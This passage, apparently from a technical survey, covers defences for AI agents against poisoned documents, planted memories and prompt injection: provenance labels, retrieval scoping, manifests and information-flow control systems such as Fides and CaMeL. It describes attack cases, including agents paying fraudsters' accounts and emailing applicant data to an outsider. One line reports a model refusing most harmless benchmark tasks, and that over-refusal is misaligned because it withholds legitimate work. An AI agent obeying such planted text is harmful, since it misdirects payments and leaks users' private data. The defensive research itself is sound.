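new odds of W = old odds of W × r / (1 − r)

With r = 0.2, the factor is 0.25, so repeating the claim lowers the probability the memory assigns to it. With r above 0.5, enough repetition will get the claim accepted. In Singh's simulation, four trusted statements established a true value before the attacker added false ones from a source with r capped at 0.2.

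| How the memory decides | 1 false statement | 3 | 10 | 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newest statement wins | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Most common statement wins | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust based on wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust capped by source | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The attack success rate against the capped memory went back up to 100% when the false statements came through a trusted tool that had read the attacker's text. It returned to 0% when the text kept its label as it passed through the tool.

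These results show how much depends on tracking, but not that anyone can do it reliably. Singh assigned the trust levels by hand and didn't implement tracking through real tools. The clean split between 0% and 100% also comes largely from the formula.

The cap caused serious errors when a true correction came from a source with a cap of 0.3. Accuracy on conflicting statements fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% in the noisiest tests. This is probably because, with two possible values, the formula treats a statement from any source below 0.5 as evidence against that statement, even when it is true. A different formula could give such a source no weight instead, but the memory would still miss the correction.

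MemLineage, from Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, implements tracking for an agent's memory. It signs every entry cryptographically, so that nobody can forge who wrote it, and records which earlier entries the agent had in view at the time. Labels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external. A new entry c takes the worst label among its parents p that influenced it enough:

label(c) = max { label(p) : w(p, c) > θ }

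where w(p, c) is the estimated influence of p on c, and θ is a threshold that the operator sets.

Ouyang and Hou tested this over two sessions. In the first, an agent retrieved a document from an outside vendor and saved a summary of it under the user's identity. In the second, the agent retrieved only the summary, which led it to try to send an email.

| Defence | Label on the summary | Email sent? |
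| --- | --- | --- |
| None | trusted | yes |
| Signatures only | trusted | yes |
| MemLineage | external | no |
| No recall of memories in the second session | trusted | no |
| Worst label of anything in view | external | no |

Signatures alone failed because the signature on the summary was genuine. It identified who had saved the summary, but not which document the summary came from.

The agent in this test followed a script, so the table shows only that the mechanism works as designed. With real models, the difference was smaller. GPT-5.3-Codex sent the email in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. GPT-5.4-mini sent it in 2 of 10 runs without a defence and in none of 10 with MemLineage, while GPT-5.2 never sent it. These samples are too small to estimate how often MemLineage would fail.

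Two simpler defences, blocking recall and giving everything the worst label in view, also stopped the email, so MemLineage's advantage has to be that it blocks less legitimate work. In a separate test of four harmless tasks, including answering questions from an outside document, MemLineage and the worst-label defence allowed all four, while blocking recall allowed none. But the worst-label defence blocked every action the user wanted in 13 cases where trusted and untrusted text appeared together. Checking the source of each detail separately, such as the recipient of a payment, allowed the user's action in 9 of those cases and still blocked all the attacker's values.

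MemLineage depends on a complete record of parents. If the system never recorded the vendor's document as a parent, the summary counts as trusted. A chain of summaries can also lose the untrusted label gradually. Suppose the estimated influence is 0.9 at the first step and falls by 30% at each later one. By the fifth step it is 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22, so a threshold of 0.3 would drop the label, though it would keep it in a chain of three. Ouyang and Hou offer a stricter mode that refuses sensitive actions based on memories with no recorded parent. This also blocks sensitive actions based on reminders the user saved directly, since those have no parent either.

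### Labels and current models

A system can show provenance labels to the model and let it decide how to use them. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with six recent models. Each acted as an office assistant over 60 simulated sessions, reading documents that contained 150 planted items in total. A planted item might be a false bank account for a supplier, which the assistant could save and use weeks later. In the "enforced" runs, software outside the model blocked any action based on an untrusted memory unless a simulated user confirmed the memory. This user approved one in ten planted values.

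| Model | Attack success: no labels | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Requests completed without help: no labels | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
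| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

The last three columns come from runs without any planted items, so they measure the cost to ordinary users.

Showing the labels was nearly enough to protect four of the six models. All six picked the trusted memory over the untrusted one in all 990 cases where both were in view and the model used one. They differed when the user had asked for an action and the only relevant memory was untrusted. Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and Gemini never used that memory, while Llama used it in 347 of 349 cases. The planted texts were simple and didn't adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

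Filtering new memories for suspicious keywords made no difference for any model. Deleting verbatim tool output after a while didn't either, and the notes that the models had written themselves remained.

Showing labels reduced most of the models' performance more than enforcing them did. Every five sessions, the system merged memories about the same topic and gave the merged memory the lowest trust level of its parts. In the runs that only showed labels, this turned details the user had supplied into untrusted memories, which expired after 20 sessions. Models that followed the labels then asked the user for the same details again. The enforced version avoided this by never merging trusted memories with untrusted ones. Tracking each claim separately, as Xu and colleagues propose, should also avoid it, though Motwani didn't test that.

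Provenance records are also useful after an attack. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains that an operator who discovers a bad memory can use the records to find the answers, actions and later memories it affected. Motwani found that this works only if the agent keeps the records when it takes notes.

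## Restricting which corpora an agent may read

Lowering an untrusted document's score only moves it down the results, so it can still reach the model if it matches the question closely enough. An operator can instead exclude the document entirely by limiting the agent's retrieval scope, which is the set of corpora, sources or documents it may read for a task. Excluding a source requires no judgement about whether its contents are true, and an attacker can't get a document back into the results by rewording it. But the agent also loses any accurate information in the excluded documents.

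### Seeing a document and acting on it

A permission-aware search system, such as the one in Microsoft 365 Copilot, returns only documents that the user may open. This does little to protect an agent from poisoned documents, because an access list doesn't record whether a document should influence the task.

The difference is easier to see with sets. For a corpus D, a user u and a task t, let

D_u = {d ∈ D : u may read d}

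D_t = {d ∈ D : everybody who can write to d may influence t}

A permission-aware index searches D_u. An agent that makes payments should search only D_u ∩ D_t, the documents that pass both tests.

Access lists are a poor substitute for D_t because whoever writes a document often decides who may open it, as when a contractor shares a file with the finance director. The lists limit how far a planted document can spread, since a contractor who can share files only within one project can't reach the assistants of people outside it, but they don't protect the people the contractor can share with.

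D_t cannot replace D_u either. An assistant that reads only documents written by the finance team is hard for outsiders to mislead, but without access lists it might show payroll records to an intern who shouldn't see them.

In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) similarly distinguish informing a decision from authorising it. A retrieved document may supply facts for a report, and a trusted directory may determine which address the report should go to, but neither can approve further disclosure. They also point out that permission at one step doesn't carry over to the next. An agent may be allowed to read a document but not to send it anywhere.

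Surveys differ on whether to separate access control from defences against poisoning. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) groups access control, encrypted search and filters for malicious text together as input-side protection. Xu and colleagues classify access control under confidentiality and control over what enters the corpus under integrity. By their count, 42 of 64 attack papers start by planting something in the corpus, but only 4 of 56 defence papers focus mainly on that stage. Two of those four trace bad answers back to their source, and the other two try to control or record what enters the corpus. Another 19 papers cover access control and privacy.

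### Filtering before or after the search

Systems enforce access lists in several places. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes searches that filter chunks by their labels, separate indexes for different groups of readers, and gateways that check permissions outside the database. Some newer designs build the policy into the vectors, for instance by rotating each group's vectors differently, so that a query from one group no longer matches another group's documents.

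A common design fetches the best *k* chunks and then removes the ones that the user may not see. By then the restricted text has left the database, and it can end up in a log or a cache before the filter runs. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 defence papers, cites a study by Namboothiri in which this design still exposed restricted text in 86.1% of test queries. It also cites a study by Budigi and Sirigiri in which rules inside the database cut leaks between customers from 0.2% of 1,000 queries to zero. Both results support moving the check into the database, but the studies' starting leak rates are too different to show how much an operator would gain. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise recommends that a document the user can't open should have no effect on that user's search results.

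The order matters for poisoned documents too. Suppose an operator has a list that correctly excludes all the planted texts G. If the system applies the list before the search, the retriever returns

E(Q; (D ∪ G) \ G) = E(Q; D)

which is the same result as without an attack. If it applies the list afterwards, the model gets

E(Q; D ∪ G) \ G

which is whatever honest text remains among the top *k*. In the black-box PoisonedRAG experiments, planted texts took 96% of the five places on Natural Questions and 100% on HotpotQA, so a late filter would have left the model with almost nothing to read. The false answer would be gone, but the attacker could still stop the system from answering. Fetching many more candidates than the model needs reduces this problem.

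### Separate indexes

An operator can avoid filtering by label by building a separate index for each role or task. The agent that pays invoices then has no connection to the index of web pages, so a mislabeled web page can't reach it. However, the operator has to store some documents several times and update every copy.

Some products set one scope for a whole company instead of one for each task, as Gemini Enterprise did at the time of GeminiJack. The *Lifecycle* survey recommends limiting an agent's memory by user, organisation, task and time, and the same four limits would make sense for documents.

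With a fixed scope, the operator also knows what the agent could read, which is hard to learn from test searches. In *ContextNest*, Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026) ran 50 queries repeatedly on 1,060 synthetic documents. Vector search with typical production settings returned a different set of documents for the same query in 80% of cases. On average, two sets shared about 61% of their combined documents. A document that is missing from test results may therefore appear later, unless it is outside the scope.

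### Checks at each hop of a graph

Some systems add a knowledge graph, a network that links documents to the people, products and companies they mention. The system first finds chunks by vector search, then follows links from the names in them to related documents. This helps with questions that need several sources, but following the links can lead to documents the agent may not read.

*Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks which infrastructure a login service depends on. The vector search checks permissions and correctly returns documents from the engineer's own company. One of them mentions a cloud supplier, whose entry in the graph links to another company's confidential incident reports. The graph search can follow that link to the reports because it doesn't check permissions.

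Thornton measured how often at least one unauthorised item entered the model's context. The rate was about 95% across 500 queries on 1,000 synthetic documents belonging to four organisations. It was 69.5% on a collection of Enron emails, with departments treated as separate owners, and 8.5% on companies' financial filings. These leaks required no attacker, because ordinary documents share names. Vector search alone leaked nothing. Rechecking permissions at every hop of the graph reduced the rate to zero on all three collections and added little delay.

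This result depends on trustworthy labels, so Thornton assumes that the system assigns them and that uploaders can't choose them. The rate stayed at zero with up to 5% of labels wrong, but Liu and colleagues describe such defences as still vulnerable when 5% to 10% are wrong.

Thornton's count of zero leaks may also miss some. Thornton doesn't count the shared names as leaks, because they belong to no organisation. But the model receives each name with its type and its top three relations, and the system extracted these relations from somebody's documents. A study of building regulations, described below, found planted claims in text of this kind.

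Thornton adds that the 2025 list of top risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit, covers weaknesses in vector search but not in graphs. The check at each hop only determines whether the user may see the next document. To protect integrity, it would have to determine whether the document's author should influence the task.

### Blocking user-generated content

The simplest limit for web search is a list of domains. A block-list lets the agent read every domain except those listed, and an allow-list lets it read only those listed.

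Zhang and colleagues tested a block-list as a defence against planted forum posts. They blocked the eight platforms they had classed as user-generated and ran all 176 of their questions through Co-STORM with and without the block. They didn't repeat the attack, but the pages it used were on blocked platforms, so the agent couldn't have read them.

| Average per question | No block | Eight domains blocked |
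| --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| of which user-generated | 2.1 | 0 |
| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Length in words | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources | 0.604 | 0.585 |

Co-STORM didn't search for replacements, so each report simply used fewer sources. The quality score fell by only 0.04 points, but the paper's abstract says that dropping user-generated content degrades the reports, and Zhang and colleagues give reasons to think the real loss is larger. A language model scored coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and its scores mostly reflect how well the agent's model writes. The diversity measure doesn't fully capture what makes forum posts distinctive, such as first-person experience. OmniThink retrieves only about six pages per question, so its reports might also lose more quality than Co-STORM's.

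These objections are reasonable. A well-written report on how to cancel a subscription could get a high score without the one forum post that explains what happens when people call. But the objections show only that the test could have missed a large loss. The experiment didn't measure whether the reports were correct, so an operator can't tell from it whether the missing posts would have made the advice better or worse. Only 3 of OpenAI Deep Research's 748 citations were to user-generated pages, which suggests that a commercial product can do without citing them.

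The protection is also limited. A list of eight domains misses smaller forums, comment sections and hacked websites. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Mochizuki and others in which 7% to 30% of the sources cited by three commercial models were easy to modify. A block-list also lets through any site that nobody has listed yet, which is a serious weakness against plans like the Social Design Agency's to build imitation encyclopedias and news outlets.

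An allow-list excludes new sites by default, but allowing a whole domain can let in untrusted text. For example, a software project may publish its official documentation on GitHub, where strangers can also post problem reports, and an operator who allows the whole domain lets in both. An agent limited to approved sites may also find nothing about a product that came out last week.

### Approved documents and the building-regulation study

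In a private corpus, an operator can approve exact versions of individual documents by listing their hashes in a manifest. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and changing a single character gives a different hash. If somebody edits an approved document, its hash no longer matches the manifest, and the system can exclude it until a person approves the change.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, tested a manifest on the UK government's guidance for building regulations. The 150 test questions asked for facts such as the minimum width of an escape stair, where a wrong number could make a building unsafe. The system, LightRAG, searches both text chunks and a knowledge graph that a language model builds from the documents.

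The defence gave each chunk c a trust score

trust(c) = w₁ · source(c) + w₂ · hash(c) − w₃ · new(c)

where source(c) is 1 if the file is in the manifest, hash(c) is 1 if its hash matches, and new(c) is 1 if the system can't trace the chunk to the manifest. Approved chunks all scored 2 and planted ones −1. The system combined this with the chunk's similarity to the question and a test for anomalies. This is formally a trust-weighted ranking, but the gap was large enough to push every planted chunk below the cutoff, so it worked as an exclusion.

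The table shows results for 72 poisoned questions, each asked three times. The third row adds checks of the graph against known values and of each sentence in the answer against its cited evidence.

| Defence | Gave the attacker's value | Answered correctly | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.7% | 42.1% | 0% |
| Manifest filter | 2.3% | 85.7% | 0% |
| Manifest filter and both other checks | 0% | 16.7% | about 80% |

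The manifest filter did far better than the full set of defences, which reached an attack success rate of zero mostly by refusing to answer. In one defended run, the search found about 55 planted chunks per question, but none of the 2,876 chunks that reached the model came from the 360 planted documents.

With the manifest filter on, 5 of 216 answers still gave the attacker's value, and none of the five cited a planted chunk. The thesis reports the full prompts for two similar cases from a later run, each recorded three times to find out how the false values got in. In all six recordings, the planted claim was in the graph's descriptions and never in the chunks. LightRAG writes these descriptions when it indexes the documents, merging information about the same thing from several sources without recording which document each part came from, so an index can launder a planted claim as an agent's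 memory can. The filter ran only when a question came in, after the planted text had become part of the graph.

He therefore recommends, above all, checking documents before indexing them and treating the right to add documents as a privilege. The same applies to anything a system derives from its documents in advance, such as summaries or the short context notes that some systems attach to chunks.

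### What a manifest costs

The manifest filter caused no loss of accuracy on unpoisoned questions. The test's design partly ensured this, because every genuine document was in the manifest and so had the same trust score. A variant with a different anomaly test lost 32 percentage points, but the manifest can't have caused that loss, for the same reason. The experimental index also held only two genuine documents, both very long, so its manifest was easier to keep up to date than one for a company wiki, which may have thousands of pages that change every week.

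A second experiment in the thesis tested a genuine document that nobody had approved. It added a 2026 amendment to the fire-safety guidance and used 20 questions that depended on the amendment.

| Status of the amendment | Questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Not in the corpus | 3 of 20 |
| In the corpus but not in the manifest | 17 of 20 |
| In the corpus and in the manifest | 16 of 20 |

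Although the manifest left out the amendment, the amendment's wording still reached the model through the graph's descriptions, just as the poison had, so the omission seemed to do no harm. The wording was distinctive enough to trace for 16 questions. It appeared in the descriptions for 14 of them and in the chunks for none.

A manifest that excluded the amendment before indexing would therefore probably have left the system at 3 correct answers out of 20. That is a better estimate of how strict admission affects accuracy when an important new document hasn't been approved yet. Accepting every new document isn't safe either. In the thesis's test with three planted fake amendment notices, the system repeated the false values in all 18 answers and presented them as current rules. Many of the answers also mentioned the correct value as the old one, so the automatic scoring marked them as correct.

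Sulpovar and colleagues propose a more elaborate manifest called ContextNest. It records who wrote and who approved each version of a document, separates editors from reviewers, and lets agents read only approved, current versions. In a test with outdated documents mixed in, agents using ContextNest passed 97% of 30 questions, compared with 90% to 93% using ordinary keyword search. That is a difference of one or two questions, and the test did not include planted documents. Sulpovar also works for a company, PromptOwl. The idea is still useful for payment agents, since an old nightly limit and a false one cause the same kind of error.

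A manifest that nobody maintains makes outdated information more likely. Suppose the finance team edits the policy to raise the Lisbon limit from €140 to €150. Until somebody updates the manifest, the new file's hash won't match, and the agent will either keep reading an approved copy of the old policy or find no policy at all.

### An agent that can pay, before and after scoping

The following example uses made-up numbers. A company's booking agent can pay from the company's account and searches three corpora:

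- a finance index, with the travel policy and a list of approved hotels, their agreed rates and their bank details, which three finance employees can edit;
- a workplace store, made up of a wiki that 400 employees and 30 contractors can edit, and the user's mailbox;
- the open web.

The three finance employees are among the 400. People give the agent six kinds of task, all of which need the finance index.

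| Task | What else the agent must read |
| --- | --- |
| State the nightly limit for a city | nothing |
| Book an approved hotel at the agreed rate | nothing |
| Book the hotel that the Lisbon office recommends | the wiki |
| Pay an invoice that a hotel has emailed | the mailbox |
| Rebook after a hotel cancels by email | the mailbox |
| Find and book today's cheapest room | the web |

The people who can influence the agent are all those who can write to anything in its scope:

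writers(scope) = the union of writers(c) over every source c in the scope

| What the agent may read | Who can write to it | Tasks it can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three corpora | anybody | 6 |
| All three, limited to what the user may open | anybody | 6 |
| Everything except the web | 430 people, and anybody who can email the user | 5 |
| The finance index and the wiki | 430 people | 3 |
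| The finance index | 3 people | 2 |

Permission-aware search changes nothing in the second row, because the user may open the policy, the wiki, their own email and any public web page. Removing only the web doesn't help much either, because a stranger can still reach the agent by email, as in EchoLeak, and the agent can no longer do one of the company's tasks. Most of the total comes from the source with the most writers, so the total falls sharply only when the operator removes every source that outsiders can write to.

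The restriction in the last row excludes nearly all possible attackers, but it also rules out four of the six tasks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often employees need those four. If most bookings are at approved hotels, the company could let the agent handle those and leave the rest to people.

The operator can also set a different scope for each stage. While looking for a room, the agent could search everything but have no access to the account. It would then show the employee a shortlist, and a separate session that reads only the finance index would make the payment. This works for approved hotels. For any other hotel, the bank details would have to come from outside that index, and a person would have to check them. If the shortlist went straight into the paying session, whoever wrote the web pages could influence the payment again.

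Memory can undo the restriction in the same way. If the agent keeps notes between tasks, anyone who could write to something it has read can influence those notes. An agent that read the web last week and searches its notes today is back in the first row, even if its list of permitted corpora excludes the web. Zhou and Zhang describe a related case in which a cached result can remain available after the agent has lost access to the source.

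Counting writers also doesn't measure how likely each one is to attack. The count of 3 would be too low if someone had taken over a finance employee's account, and it leaves out people who supply the information that the three employees enter.

### Poison inside approved sources

Suppose a hotel's new bank details arrive by email, and one of the three finance employees copies them into the approved list. If the email was fraudulent, the agent's most trusted corpus now contains false details. The agent never read the email, and it passes every check on which corpora it may read. Companies faced this kind of fraud before they had agents, and the same remedies apply, such as calling the hotel on a number the company already has. But an agent that treats the finance index as reliable may pay many invoices before anyone notices the fraud.

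Public sources have the same weakness on a larger scale. Zhang and colleagues mention the "Zhemao hoaxes" on Chinese Wikipedia, where one editor wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that went undiscovered for over a decade, until 2022. An agent with Chinese Wikipedia on its allow-list would have been permitted to read all of them.

Approved documents can also mislead without an attacker. The building-regulation thesis tested a system with five questions about the dates of rules, using each of two larger collections that included genuine amendments. For each collection, one of the system's five answers presented a rule as current when it wasn't yet in force. An agent limited to an approved list of official documents still has to work out whether each document applies today.

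### When a model chooses the scope

In the booking example, a person decided in advance which sources each task needs. This is practical for six tasks but not for an assistant that takes any request. Zhou and Zhang note that a user usually states a goal, and the agent often discovers which resources it needs only after starting work. A scope that is too narrow stops the agent from finding what it needs, and one wide enough for every possibility offers little protection.

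Some systems therefore have a model choose the permissions. Zhou and Zhang's survey includes a design that grants permissions whose descriptions closely match the meaning of the task, and another that selects permissions to cover a plan the agent has proposed. The model can make mistakes with either method. Liu and colleagues report on a filter called ARBITER that used a model to infer which documents suited a user's role. Over 389 queries, it was right 85% of the time and had an F1 score of 0.89, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. Another filter, for confidential company information, caught only 74% of what it should have when the user's question didn't name the project.

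These tests covered judgements about who may see a document, not whether it should influence a task. A model would probably find deciding whether a document should influence a task at least as hard, since the request may not hint that a source is unreliable. None of the systems tested faced an attacker trying to widen the scope.

When the scope is chosen matters more here than the model's average accuracy. If the agent can widen its own scope after reading a web page, whoever wrote the page may be able to persuade it to do so. Choosing the scope from the user's request and the operator's settings, before the agent reads anything else, prevents this. Zhou and Zhang describe Conseca, a system that derives its rules only from context the operator has marked as trusted. They also describe credentials that an agent can narrow but never widen when it passes them to another agent, so a misled agent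 can't pass on more access than it has.

An early choice of corpora will sometimes leave out one the agent needs, and the agent then has to ask for access. If it asks the user, a planted document may have prompted that request, for example by saying that the correct bank details are on another site. The user sees only a plausible reason to open one more source. The agent could name the document that prompted the request and say who can edit it, which would give the user some basis for refusing.

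## Restricting what retrieved text can cause an agent to do

Limiting the booking agent to the finance index kept strangers' text away from it, but also prevented it from doing four of its six tasks. The company could instead let the agent read the web and the mailbox, and limit what the text it finds there can cause it to do. The agent could then summarise a stranger's email, but the email couldn't determine where a payment goes.

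Information-flow control restricts what retrieved text can cause an agent to do by labelling data according to its origin and sensitivity, and checking the labels before each action. Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of the method in 1976, long before AI agents existed. In an agent, ordinary software outside the language model does the checking. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model shouldn't do it because, even if the model correctly denied unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker could exploit the other 1%.

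### How labels combine

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present Fides, a Microsoft system that attaches a two-part label to everything the agent handles. The integrity part is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality part is the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result is untrusted if either of them is, and

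readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose the finance director and the hotel may read an email, and the finance director and the head of HR may read the payroll. Only the finance director may read anything the agent writes using both the email and the payroll.

Fides checks two rules before a tool runs:

- A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the decision to take it and all its details are trusted.
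- Data may leave through a channel only if everybody who receives it is allowed to read it.

These rules cover whether an outsider's email should affect the use of private files, which the permission checks in EchoLeak did not. However, Fides by default treats the answer shown to the user as harmless. In EchoLeak the data leaked through the answer, so an operator would have to apply the confidentiality rule to answers too.

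### One payment, from retrieval to refusal

Suppose an employee asks the booking agent to pay an emailed invoice that appears to be from a Lisbon hotel. A fraudster sent the email, and the invoice lists the fraudster's bank account.

| Step | Integrity label | What Fides does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The employee asks the agent to pay the invoice | trusted | passes the request to the model |
| The search returns the email with the account number | untrusted | stores the number and shows the model only a name for it, such as "account 1" |
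| The model proposes a payment to "account 1" | decision trusted, account number untrusted | looks up the number and its label |
| The payment reaches the policy check | one detail untrusted | blocks the payment |

Fides doesn't need to check whether the account number is false. It would also block a payment to the hotel's real account if the number came from the email.

A simpler system would let the model read the email, which would make the whole conversation and every later decision untrusted, including a payment to an approved hotel. Hiding the number avoids this and lets the operator set different rules for different details. For example, the operator might require a message's recipient, but not its text, to be trusted.

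In this example, the agent could take the account number from the trusted finance index. But the amount appears only in the email, so a rule that every detail must come from a trusted source would still block the payment. The company could accept an untrusted amount up to some limit, or ask the employee to confirm it.

When the agent has to understand the hidden text, Fides passes it to a second model that has no tools, and that model's answer keeps the untrusted label. An operator can make an exception for very short answers, since a planted command can hardly fit into a reply that can only be yes or no. Zhou and Zhang point out that a short answer can still do harm: if the question is whether a draft is approved for release, a single "yes" could lead the agent to send a confidential document outside the company.

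### What Fides prevented and what it cost

Costa and colleagues tested Fides with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the number of planted commands that succeeded in separate runs with attacks.

| System | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
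| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent, rules enforced | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 0 |
| Fides, rules enforced | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 0 |

Averaged over the four settings, the rules cut the share of tasks completed from 84% to 42%, and Fides raised it only to 50%. With o1, a stronger model at the time, Fides's lead over the ordinary agent under the same rules grew from 8 percentage points to 16. The rules should block some of the lost tasks. Many of the banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also what an attacker would want.

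The zeros depend on how the team set up the labels and rules. They marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels matched the attacks perfectly. An operator labelling a real mailbox wouldn't know which fields an attack would use. The rules in this test also checked only the decision to take an action, not its details, so they could stop a planted command to make a payment but not a false account number in a payment the user had requested.

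### Fixing the plan before reading

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, goes further by settling the agent's steps before it reads anything untrusted:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program to do the task.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When a step requires understanding retrieved text, the interpreter gives the text to a separate model without tools.
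3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and a policy allows or denies each tool call.

A planted command can't add a step, because the planning model never sees it. But *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that this separation alone may not stop an attacker from changing the data in a correctly chosen step, such as the account number in a payment. The records and the policy are meant to prevent such changes.

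Retrieved text can also affect which of the planned steps run. If the program books a second hotel when the first is full, a false web page can trigger the second booking. *SPA* (2026) handles this by labelling each step according to its context as well as its inputs:

label(step) = label(context) ⊔ label(input 1) ⊔ … ⊔ label(input n)

where ⊔ combines labels as above. If the agent loops over an untrusted list of hotels, everything it does inside the loop is untrusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for a formal model of agents: changing untrusted data can't change any value that tests as trusted. Costa and colleagues chose a weaker guarantee for Fides, which covers direct flows of data but not what somebody could infer from the order of the agent's actions. They considered full protection too restrictive for practical use.

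### CaMeL with recent models

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which a coordinating agent delegates work to specialised agents. They attempted 949 attacks for each model and set-up.

| Model | Attack success: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
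| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% | 69% | 54% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 87% | 73% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% | 78% | 38% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 76% | 42% | 27% |

The remaining attacks in the "CaMeL in each agent" column worked because one agent's data became another agent's instructions. In a separate demonstration, the coordinating agent copied a database summary containing a planted command into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user, and the agent emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that nearly any hierarchy of such agents has this weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted data. Their fix, Multi-CaMeL, sends retrieved values in a separate field that the receiving agent's planning model can't read.

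The newer models lost fewer tasks than the older ones. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks, and this partly explains its low figures. It completed 91% of the other 45 tasks without CaMeL and 84% with either version. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's completion rate from 88% to 80% and Fable 5's from 88% to 68%.

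Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data, so it couldn't add a step when a result required one. Also, when an agent couldn't find records for the requested dates, it sometimes returned records for nearby dates, and the fixed program used them anyway.

CaMeL prevented no attacks on GPT-5.5 in this benchmark, because none succeeded without it. The case for using it anyway is that real attackers adapt. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public contest in which people successfully attacked every frontier model tested. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, although the current interpreter can occasionally miss that a value depends on untrusted data.

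The team set no policies on data, so these tests, like those of Fides, provide little evidence about false values in planned actions. Adding such policies would make CaMeL safer but would probably reduce the number of ordinary tasks it can complete.

### Separate agents and the Rule of Two

CaMeL builds on a simpler design that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model reads untrusted text without any tools and another uses tools without seeing that text. A company can apply the same idea by having one agent read and another act. This protection fails if the reading agent passes a free-text summary to the acting agent.

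A complete ban on tools would stop the reading agent from following a link or opening another file. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) shows how the agent can keep its tools while label checks restrict what it can do with them once it has read untrusted text.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule that requires no labels on individual pieces of data. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

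- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, a person must approve the agent's actions or there must be another reliable check. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its last property includes changing things, so it also covers harmful actions such as making a wrong booking.

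One of Meta's examples is a travel assistant that searches the web and has the user's private details. The user has to confirm every reservation or payment, and the assistant can't visit web addresses it has constructed itself. Another is an internal coding agent that can access and change production systems without approval, so the developers filter its sources by author.

An agent's permissions can also change during a session. For instance, it can research on the web and then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

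The rule is easy to apply but coarse. After the booking agent has read one web page, it needs approval for every payment in that session, even one unrelated to the page. Fides could allow that payment because the page's text would still be hidden from the model.

### When everything becomes untrusted

Labels only get stricter as an agent combines data, so a long task can leave the agent unable to do much, a problem researchers call label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured label creep in a simulator while varying the number of agents, their connections and their tools. These choices strongly affected how much work the rules blocked, but no design avoided label creep completely. The paper concludes that systems also need controlled ways to relax labels.

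Nobody can see exactly which inputs a language model used, so a cautious system gives the model's output the strictest label of any document it read. *Sightline* (2026) instead estimates which inputs affected the output. On an agent running Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels and missed a real influence in 3.9% of episodes. No attack got past the integrity policy in these tests. But with an estimate, the system loses the certainty that is the main reason to use information-flow control, and an attacker would look for the influences it misses.

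*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that record how much information an output contains about each input, not just whether it contains any. It also describes endorsement, a standard exception that lets a system trust selected outside data for one defined purpose. A coding agent may need endorsement because it has to follow instructions in public documentation to use a software package.

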